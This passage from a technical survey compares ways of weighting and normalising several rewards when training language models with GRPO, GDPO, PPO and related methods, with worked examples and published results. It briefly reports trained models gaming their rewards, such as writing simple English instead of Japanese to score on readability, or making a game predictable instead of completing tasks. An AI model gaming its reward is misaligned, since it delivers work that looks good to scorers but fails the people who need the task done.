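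In the earlier mathematics example, half the answers are correct, so the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a weight of 1, its effective weight is 0.5. The preference reward has a standard deviation of 1.0 and a weight of 0.5, so its effective weight is also 0.5, if both spreads are similar within each prompt. Switching to a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 would raise the preference reward's effective weight to 2.0 without changing the weights in the code.

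A low effective weight is a problem when a reward has a small spread only because of its scale. It can be acceptable when the spread shrinks because the policy has learned to satisfy the reward. For example, the standard deviation of a reward of 0 or 1 falls from 0.5 when half the responses score 1 to 0.1 when 99 per cent do, so the reward's influence fades as the policy improves on it.

Ichihara and colleagues saw this problem when they trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese. They used one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability reward had the larger spread. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

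To correct this, MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them. With two uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its original scale. On the Llama model, accuracy ended at 0.66 and readability at 0.69. When GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with those of the starting models, MO-GRPO had a higher win rate than GRPO in all five combinations of model and target language. For the Llama model translating into Japanese, the win rate was 68.8 per cent with MO-GRPO and 35.6 per cent with GRPO.

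### Where to normalise

Reward code can normalise at several points, and only some of these change the balance between rewards. The table shows the effect of normalising at each point on the two rewards with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.1.

| What the code normalises | Influence of the two rewards | Effect across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 to 1 | Prompts with widely varying totals produce larger advantages |
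| The sum, within each prompt's group (GRPO) | 12 to 1 | Every prompt with any variation gets advantages of similar size |
| The advantages of the whole batch (common in PPO) | 12 to 1 | Prompts keep their relative sizes |
| Each reward, within each prompt's group | 1 to 1 | Even a tiny difference in one reward becomes full-sized |
| Each reward, over the whole batch or past scores | About 1 to 1 | A reward that barely varies on one prompt stays small there |

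Normalising each reward also changes its effective weight. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, with fixed statistics, the policy is optimised for a sum in which each point of reward $k$ has weight $w_k/\sigma_k$ instead of $w_k$. In the example, the weight per point becomes 0.83 for the first reward and 10 for the second.

Whether to normalise rewards before weighting them depends on the reward. If a developer has decided how many correct answers are worth one safety violation, normalising the rewards separately undoes that decision. A preference score has no natural unit, so a weight per standard deviation is easier to interpret.

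### How GDPO works

The most influential method of this kind comes from Nvidia. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, released it in January 2026, and *GDPO* later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. The name stands for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation. For response $j$ and reward $k$, the code first computes a separate advantage within the prompt's group, then adds these with their weights:

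$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = w_1 A_1^{(j)} + \dots + w_n A_n^{(j)}$$

Finally, it normalises $A$ over the whole batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

An example with two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1, illustrates the difference from GRPO. The table leaves out the batch step, which rescales every row in the same way.

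| Rewards of the first response | Rewards of the second response | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives the second response the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or on both. The gap between the totals and the standard deviation are both twice as large in the second row as in the first, so they cancel. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so a response that scores higher on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that scores higher on only one.

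GDPO does not always give different advantages to responses with equal total reward. Liu and colleagues write that it would give non-zero advantages to three responses that each earn exactly one of the two rewards, but with equal weights these advantages are all zero. Each response's second reward is 1 minus its first, so the two normalised values are exact opposites and cancel.

When GDPO gives different advantages to responses with the same total reward, it favours those with the rarer reward. Suppose one response out of four earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and one earns neither. GRPO gives the first three responses the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.63 to the response with the rarer reward, 0.37 to each of the two with the more common one, and −1.37 to the last. This helps correctness when correct answers are rarer than short ones, but would help brevity if short answers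 were rarer.

The same loss of information occurs with continuous scores. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that GRPO cannot distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same total, given the same competing responses. When they trained models to describe images, using rewards for precision, coverage and fluency, GDPO's normalisation gave better results than GRPO.

### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

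In the tool-calling experiments, the policy had to choose a tool and write its arguments in a fixed format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per question, and averaged five runs:

| Model size | Method | Tool-calling accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
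| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion | Before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

The gains over GRPO are modest, but the failure without division is more striking, and the different reward scales may explain it. When all four responses to a question are equally correct, ordinary GRPO divides by the spread of the format reward alone, so format differences produce full-sized advantages. Without the division, those differences are small compared with correctness gaps of up to 6 points on other questions.

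For mathematics, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, each 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GDPO and GRPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Correctness then recovered further with GDPO than with GRPO. With GRPO, it began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. The table shows results on AIME 2024, where "over limit" is the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

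| Model | Accuracy before (%) | GRPO | GDPO | Over limit before (%) | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-Instruct, 4 billion | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO on these difficult problems, but no model finished above its starting accuracy. On four easier test sets, GDPO was clearly better for the smallest model, while the two methods were within about 1 percentage point of each other for the larger models. Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's late decline to inaccurate advantages. The curves are consistent with that explanation but can't separate it from other causes, because GDPO differs from GRPO in both the separate normalisation and the batch step.

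In the programming experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model received one reward for the share of tests passed and another for length, which only fully correct programs could earn. On four test sets, the model passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests when trained with GDPO than with GRPO, and its responses were of similar length. With a third reward for programs that run without errors, the share of tests passed was nearly the same for both methods, but GDPO's share of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

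### Changed weights and a conditioned reward

Normalising rewards to equal spreads doesn't make the effect of their weights predictable, because the policy still tends to drift towards the easier reward. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses on AIME changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

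They then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With equal weights, every total is twice Li and colleagues' gated reward with $b = 1$, so GRPO computes the same advantages for both.

On AIME, conditioning raised GRPO's accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and GDPO's from 53.1 to 57.7, above the starting model's 55.4. But more responses were overlong, 29.2 per cent with GRPO and 12.3 per cent with GDPO. With conditioning, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses, as a developer would expect. For this model, changing the condition for the reward gave more control than changing its weight.

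Verma draws a similar lesson from four failed runs with methods of this kind. The first normalised five rewards separately, and Verma concluded that this diluted the correctness signal. If five uncorrelated rewards have equal weights, each has a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage. None of the four runs beat a baseline that made the secondary rewards depend on correctness. One ran out of memory and others used different reward designs, so the four runs are weak evidence against GDPO in general.

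A condition can also keep other rewards from outweighing a safety rule. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that under GDPO, a response that violates safety can still get a positive advantage if its other rewards are high enough. The same can happen with any plain weighted sum.

### When the spread is tiny

Dividing by the standard deviation probably helped the format reward in the tool-calling runs by amplifying it, but this amplification can also ruin a run. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO gives the same advantages whether a small length reward has a weight of 0.1 or 0.001, as the previous section showed.

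The best evidence that this causes collapse comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Wang used GRPO to train language models on household tasks in a text-based game. The models received 10 points for success and a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on this extra reward. The largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend as the weight increased tenfold, and every run ended with a success rate of 1 per cent or less.

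In these collapses, the model learned to make the game predictable instead of completing its tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without the extra reward. This is strong evidence that the division was necessary for the collapse.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, report a similar problem with length rewards. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, giving correct answers a bonus for brevity and adding a small length penalty to wrong ones. Before training, the model solved 88.8 per cent of the MATH-500 problems with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 1,200 steps, the results were:

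| Weight of the penalty on wrong answers | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first seed | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | 59.6 | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8 | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8 | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2 | 1,453 |

All three runs that penalised wrong answers collapsed, even at the smallest weight, but so did one of the two runs without the penalty. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that length rewards are risky under GRPO than that penalising wrong answers causes the collapse.

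They write that the advantages diverge as the lengths in an all-wrong group become similar, but their own calculation for two responses gives an advantage of size 1 for any difference in length. The problem is instead that a one-token difference counts as much as a thousand-token difference. Their explanation also assumes that long wrong answers are penalised more than short ones, but the reward formula they print for these runs penalises short ones more.

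Some developers leave out the division by the spread of rewards within a group. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs for AMD graphics processors. Early in training, most programs in a group failed or earned similar partial rewards, so the spread was small. The team reports that dividing by it made training collapse and that removing the division solved the problem. They rate the choice as critical, but the rating is qualitative.

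*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient, which supports the general concern. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on a prompt. If the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the bound grows 25-fold.

GDPO partly solves this problem by multiplying each reward by its weight after the division. A weight of 0.1 therefore still reduces the length reward's advantages tenfold in a group where every answer is wrong. The final batch step can undo this reduction if almost every group in the batch has only wrong answers, because the spread of the whole batch is then small too.

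But GDPO also magnifies tiny differences on prompts where GRPO would not. When only some answers are correct, GRPO divides by a standard deviation that mostly reflects correctness, so a length difference of a few tokens stays small. GDPO divides the length reward by its own standard deviation, which gives that difference full weight. Olaleye and colleagues note that this matters little for rewards of 0 or 1 with four responses per prompt, because the standard deviation of those rewards is 0.50 or 0.58 whenever they vary. It matters more for continuous scores such as a preference reward, because when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the differences between their scores may be mostly noise.

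### Correlated rewards

Separate normalisation also does not account for correlation between rewards. If two normalised rewards have weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8, the covariance of the summed advantage with the first reward is $1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 1.24$, and with the second it is $0.3 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1.10$. Training therefore pushes the policy to raise the second reward almost as strongly as the first, although the second has a much lower weight. Conditioning a reward on correctness can produce such a correlation, because wrong answers then score low on both.

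Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by whitening, a transformation that turns the rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them. With two rewards weighted $a$ and $b$, whitening gives the lighter one a negative weight if their correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If accuracy has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3, whitening makes the format weight negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. In one mathematics run, the correlation was about 0.98, and whitening changed the weights to 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so normalisation can make a reward fall.

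In tool calling with three rewards, whitening gave a higher training reward than GDPO with all seven random seeds, by 3.8 per cent on average, but its accuracy on held-out questions was slightly lower.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use correlations differently. The variance of a summed reward equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms, so large-scale rewards dominate GRPO's denominator. In their example with three rewards, the third has a variance of 14.17, which is 91 per cent of the sum of 15.55. CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's numerator but replaces the covariances with correlations $\rho_{kl}$:

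$$\hat A^{(j)} = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

Here each $r_k$ already includes its weight. In the example, the correlations add up to 5.39, so the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32 and every advantage becomes 1.7 times as large.

CorrGRPO therefore changes the size of a prompt's update but not the balance between rewards within the group. A reward with 12 times the spread keeps 12 times the influence. The method does avoid magnifying small spreads. If all eight answers are wrong and one earns a brevity reward of 0.1, that answer's advantage is about 0.09, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. But when two rewards of different scales have a correlation close to −1, the correlations add up to almost 0, which can make the advantages very large.

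Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on seven rewards for code. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four test sets.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 billion | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

CorrGRPO did best at every size, while GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest. The comparison does not include GRPO without the division, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using correlations rather than from avoiding small denominators.

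All these methods give every token in a response the same advantage. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns each reward's advantage to the tokens that matter for it, such as those that determine whether a tool call has the right format.

### What carries over to PPO

Effective weights matter in PPO too, because it also trains on a weighted sum. GDPO does not transfer directly, because PPO usually samples one response per prompt and so has no group to normalise within. The usual substitute is to normalise each reward using statistics from past scores. *One Model for All* (2026) does this in PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, subtracting each reward's running mean and dividing by twice its running standard deviation. The critic has a separate output for each reward.

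This avoids magnifying tiny differences on a single prompt, but it does not exactly equalise the rewards' influence. Suppose preference scores have a variance of 1, and three quarters of it comes from differences between prompts. An accurate critic predicts those differences, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.5 in the advantages. A task reward that also has a variance of 1, all of it within prompts, would have twice the influence. A developer can therefore estimate effective weights before a PPO run by sampling several responses per prompt and measuring each reward's spread within each prompt.

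Running statistics change the scale of each reward during training, as they do with a single reward, and this shifts the balance between the terms. When the share of responses that score 1 on a 0-or-1 reward rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so normalisation increases the value of one point from 2 to 3.3.

Normalising the advantages of a whole batch leaves the balance between rewards alone, but it can interact badly with weights on individual tokens. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at Amazon to call tools with arguments in the user's language. A Spanish request for gluten-free bread, for example, should produce a Spanish item name. They tried tripling the reward on the tokens that make up argument values:

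| Optimiser | Token weight | Arguments in the right language (%) | Whole call correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 74.0 | 55.3 |
| GRPO | 3 | 77.7 | 55.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 71.1 | 45.4 |
| PPO | 3 | 50.8 | 25.9 |

The weighting helped GRPO slightly and severely damaged PPO. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the damage to PPO's batch normalisation. Normalisation could cause it by giving correct tokens negative advantages. Suppose every token in a batch of good responses has an advantage of 0.2, and half the tokens belong to argument values. Tripling the advantages of those tokens raises them to 0.6 and the batch average to 0.4. Subtracting that average leaves the other tokens, including the correct tool names, with an advantage of −0.2, so PPO makes them less likely.

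The experiment changed only the token weight, so it does not test this explanation. The critic could also have fitted the altered rewards poorly. Applying the token weights after normalising the advantages in a PPO run would help separate the two causes, because the weights could no longer change the sign of any advantage.

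## Choosing fixed weights

Developers can work out how much influence a given weight will give a reward by measuring how widely each reward varies. To choose the weights, they also need to decide how much of one reward they would give up to gain some of another.

### Weights as prices

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one reward makes up for a loss in the other. If the task reward has a weight of 1 and the preference reward has a weight of 0.5, a policy that gains 0.2 in preference reward and loses 0.1 in task reward keeps the same total.

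On a graph with average preference reward on the horizontal axis and average task reward on the vertical axis, each policy is a point, and all points with the same total lie on a line with slope $-w_p/w_t$, here −0.5. Maximising the total means moving this line up and to the right until it touches the last reachable point. That point is on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one reward without losing some of another. Where the front is smooth, its slope there equals the slope of the line. Among policies with the same KL divergence, a weight ratio of 0.5 therefore selects the one where raising preference reward further would lower task reward by half a point for each point gained.

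The weights set the rate at which the policy trades one reward for another, but how much of each reward it ends up with also depends on the shape of the Pareto front. A developer who wants 80 per cent accuracy cannot calculate the right weights without knowing that shape.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Suppose a developer can choose only between three finished policies. The total is $w$ times the task reward plus $1-w$ times the preference reward.

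| Policy | Task reward | Preference reward | Total at $w=0.4$ | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.525 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

All three are on the Pareto front, because none beats another on both rewards. But B never has the highest total, because it beats A only when $w$ is below 0.46 and beats C only when $w$ is above 0.54. On the graph, B lies below the straight line from A to C. A small change in weight can also change the task reward sharply. Raising $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the best policy from C to A, which raises the task reward from 0.30 to 0.90.

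Several papers object to weighted sums on these grounds. *ParetoHqD* (2025), which selects existing responses as training data, points out that only the ends of a dented front can have the highest weighted sum. That is correct for a fixed set of responses. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) extends the objection to online reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses throughout training.

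The extension is less certain, because a policy can choose between behaviors at random. A policy that behaves like A half the time and like C the other half averages 0.60 on the task and 0.50 on preference, which is at least as good as B on both. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the average rewards reachable by such policies form a convex set, meaning one without dents. Every point on the front then has the highest weighted total for some choice of weights. A language model can in principle represent these mixtures, since next-token probabilities can describe any distribution over responses.

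The best policy still jumps between A and C at $w = 0.5$. At that weight, A, C and every mixture of them have a total of 0.55, so the weight does not determine which one training will produce. At any other weight, the best policy is purely A or purely C. Lu and colleagues remove the ties by adding a strongly concave term, such as the policy's entropy, to the reward. The front then curves everywhere, and each set of weights has one best result, which moves continuously as the weights change.

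The KL penalty has the same effect. Suppose A and C are two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, and no others exist. The formula for the optimal policy then gives the probability of A:

| Weight $w$ on the task | Probability of A at $\beta = 0.05$ | Probability of A at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
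| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

With the smaller $\beta$, the jump becomes a steep but continuous slope. The larger $\beta$ makes the weight easy to adjust but keeps the policy from getting close to either extreme. Lu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a simulated hopping robot using an algorithm related to Q-learning with an entropy term. A stronger term made training faster and steadier, but the strongest lowered final performance.

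*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results. In the example with $\beta = 0.05$, six of the nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 put A within about 1 percentage point of 0 or 100 per cent. Reaching 25 and 75 per cent takes weights of about 0.454 and 0.546. The paper's method trains at a few weights, measures the distances between neighbouring results, and uses these distances to choose new weights that should space the results evenly.

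These proofs concern the exact optimum, which a real run may not reach. If a sweep never finds a balanced policy, the cause may be a small $\beta$ or poor optimisation, even though suitable weights exist. A balanced average can also be misleading, because half of the users may get a correct but unpopular answer and the other half a popular but wrong one. In a noise-free calculation for GRPO by Li and colleagues, one set of weights led to a policy that took the shortcut 74 per cent of the time and made a serious attempt the other 26 per cent. A developer who needs every response to be acceptable on both rewards should also check the scores of individual responses.

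### Running a sweep

A sweep trains the same starting model with several sets of weights and compares the results. Three rewards with five values for each weight give $5^3 = 125$ combinations, but many are nearly redundant. If the values are 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, 64 combinations repeat the ratios of another at a different overall scale, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$. Fixing the most important weight at 1 leaves $5^2 = 25$ combinations, and the developer can tune $\beta$ separately.

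If one run takes 200 GPU-hours (25 hours on eight GPUs), the costs are:

| Design | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 125 combinations, three seeds each | 375 | 75,000 |
| One weight fixed, three seeds each | 75 | 15,000 |
| One weight fixed, one seed each, then four more seeds for the best four | 41 | 8,200 |

The design that uses the least compute has a noisy first round. If results vary between seeds by 5 percentage points, as in Verma's experiments, the best of 25 equally good settings will score about 10 points too high. The developer should therefore compare the finalists using only the four new runs of each. Even then, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two settings is about 7 points, so the sweep can rule out bad weights but cannot identify the best ones precisely.

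A sweep over widely spaced weights is more useful than one in small steps, since Liu and colleagues saw a clear response only when they cut the length weight to a quarter. The prompts should also match the final mixture in difficulty, because the simple model by Li and colleagues implies that a sweep on easy prompts can select a weight that is too high for hard ones.

The weighted total is a poor way to choose between runs, because the weights differ from run to run. In the earlier example with three responses, choosing the highest total would select the preference weight of 3, which lowered the task reward. A better criterion is fixed in advance and applied to every run, such as the highest win rate in blind human comparisons among policies that lose no more than 2 points of accuracy.

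In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) gave helpfulness a weight $w$ and harmlessness $1-w$, and tried nine values of $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared these values by how many responses beat the starting model's median on both properties, as scored by a larger reward model that was not used in training. With the same reward models and criterion, the best $w$ was 0.6 for PPO but 0.5 for picking the best of several responses from the starting model. The larger model learned from the same comparisons as the training reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

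A full grid search is impractical when there are many rewards. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) uses GRPO with six rewards to train a model that writes case reports on rare diseases. Five values for each weight would mean 15,625 combinations. The researchers instead chose default weights in two tiers by judgement and compared them with four alternatives, using the same starting checkpoint, data and training budget. The default had the highest average score, 71.7, while removing the reward for the source's identifier and rescaling the other weights gave 69.8. A gap that small could come from the choice of seed, so the test is better evidence that the default is reasonable than that it is the best.

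### Fitting weights to ranked responses

If people can agree on which responses should rank higher, they can fit the weights before any reinforcement learning. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $R_{\text{rm}}$, and added a weighted sum of rule scores:

$$R = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

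Each $\phi_i$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that a statement about the response is true, such as "the response contains a short apology", or that the response belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal". For each prompt, the team generated four responses of known rank, for example an ideal refusal, two clumsy refusals and one response with forbidden content. They then chose the weights to minimise the average, over pairs in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$, of

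$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R(b) - R(a)\big)$$

Suppose the helpfulness model scores an ideal refusal 0.5 and a harmful answer 2.0. The loss is $1 + 2.0 - 0.5 = 2.5$. If the rules add 1.5 to the refusal's score and subtract 1.5 from the harmful answer's, the scores become 2.0 and 0.5, and the loss is 0. Increasing the rule weights further would not reduce the loss on this pair. Fitting the weights therefore adapts them to the scale of the reward model, unlike setting them by hand.

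Fitting took a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The team could also check on held-out examples whether the total ranked responses correctly before paying for a PPO run. After PPO, researchers who did not know which model had written each response judged the results:

| Training | Responses without unsafe content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) |
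|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| With fitted rule rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights, from 1 for the ideal class to −1 for forbidden content, and the same weights multiplied by ten. With these, the model generally refused more safe requests than with the fitted weights, but it sometimes also behaved more safely. The better choice depends on how the product should balance these two aims.

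The fit uses only responses that existed before training, so PPO may still find new responses that the total reward ranks wrongly. The method suits behaviour that people can describe in rules, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay.

A related method, *ENCORE* (2025), weights safety rules by the entropy of their ratings, giving less weight to rules whose ratings are more spread out. It needs no ranked examples, but low entropy can mean either that a rule is clear or that it is uninformative. For example, a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and so gets a high weight, even though it cannot affect how the responses rank.

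### Switching between scores

Meta avoided an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness in *Llama 2* (2023), which used PPO with a separate reward model for each. The combined score was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The code then applied the logit function, which undoes the squeezing into that range, and rescaled the results to balance them with the KL penalty.

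With this rule, a very helpful answer to an ordinary prompt cannot make up for a safety score of 0.10. Above the threshold, a higher safety score does not increase the reward on ordinary prompts. On Meta's test set, 89 per cent of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses scored below it.

The switch can even lower the combined score when a response becomes safer. Suppose an unhelpful response has a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.14, which gives it a combined score of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, the switch selects helpfulness and the combined score falls to 0.05. For a helpful response with $R_h = 0.95$, the same change raises the combined score from 0.14 to 0.95. These jumps may also make the total harder for the critic to predict.

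More recent work uses similar conditions. In GDPO's experiments, for example, only correct answers can earn the length reward. Liu and colleagues found that this kept the policy from optimizing aggressively for short answers at the start of training. Correct answers still earn reward for being correct as well, so a response never loses reward by becoming correct.

### Adding log-sigmoid scores

A weighted sum lets a very high score on one reward make up for failure on another. Wang and colleagues reduce this effect by transforming each preference score before adding:

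$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response that counts as good enough for that prompt. Each $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is a preference probability, as in PAR, but for property $i$ alone. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property. Two responses from the paper illustrate the difference:

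| Response | Probability on helpfulness | Probability on harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Uneven | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sum is the same for both responses. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability and the KL coefficient is 1, the transformed sum makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely as the other.

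The transform has no weights, but the developer still has to balance the rewards by choosing their reference scores. A reward with a lower reference levels off sooner, so training concentrates on the other. For PPO, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores, after the sweep of ordinary sums had favoured a higher weight on helpfulness.

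In their PPO runs, the transformed sum beat the best ordinary weighted sum across a range of KL divergences. It did so even at low KL, where over-optimisation is slight, which supports the claim that combining the rewards differently helped. The advantage grew at higher KL because the transform also gives less credit for very high scores.

A later test by Fu and colleagues was less favourable to the log-sigmoid transform. They applied it to a single reward in a PPO comparison of shaping methods. Its win rate was 47.6 per cent, far above that of the unshaped score but well below PAR's, and the model ended slightly worse than it started. One possible reason is that the log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so very poor responses can still produce large negative rewards that are hard for the critic to fit. The test does not cover sums of several rewards, where the transform is meant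 to strongly penalise failure on any one of them.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes failed attempts to combine the PPO losses of several objectives non-linearly. In one attempt, replacing the critic's estimates with observed returns added more variance than clipping could control. Wang and colleagues instead transform the rewards before PPO uses them, which leaves the optimiser unchanged.

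### Merging models trained on single rewards

A cheaper way to explore trade-offs is to train one model per reward and average their parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start every run from the same fine-tuned model and combine the results as

$$\theta = \lambda_1 \theta_1 + \dots + \lambda_n \theta_n$$

where $\theta_i$ holds the parameters of the model trained on reward $i$ and the coefficients $\lambda_i$, which have nothing to do with the $\lambda$ of GAE, add up to 1. With three rewards and coefficients in steps of 0.2, three training runs yield 21 models to evaluate. A sweep with one weight fixed would take 25 training runs for a similar number.

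Rame and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA-7B to summarise text, with two reward models for each dataset. They compared the merged models with separate runs on different weighted sums by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where lower is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for separate training. Merging therefore came close to the results of the separate runs with much less compute.

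The method relies on the models staying close enough that averaging their parameters still gives a good model. This is doubtful when one of the rewards is easy to exploit. In experiments by Li and colleagues, training for brevity alone led to guesses of about nine tokens, and including such a model in the average could damage the merged model. Merged models therefore need to be checked for broken text as well as for average rewards. *ParetoHqD* includes the rate of collapsed outputs in its comparison with Rewarded Soups.

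Merging coefficients also differ from reward weights. A developer who finds a good mixture at $\lambda = 0.7$ can use the merged model directly, or treat 0.7 as a starting guess for a weighted sum of rewards and test a few values near it.

### How published recipes set their weights

The recipes in this section give more detail than most, and they chose their weights in different ways:

| Recipe | Optimiser | How the developers set the balance | What they compared it with |
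|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | PPO | Switch at a safety score of 0.15 | Precision and recall of the threshold, but no other rule |
| Mu and colleagues | PPO | Fit to ranked responses | Two sets of hand-set weights |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary sum | PPO | Sweep over nine weights | The other eight weights and the log-sigmoid sum |
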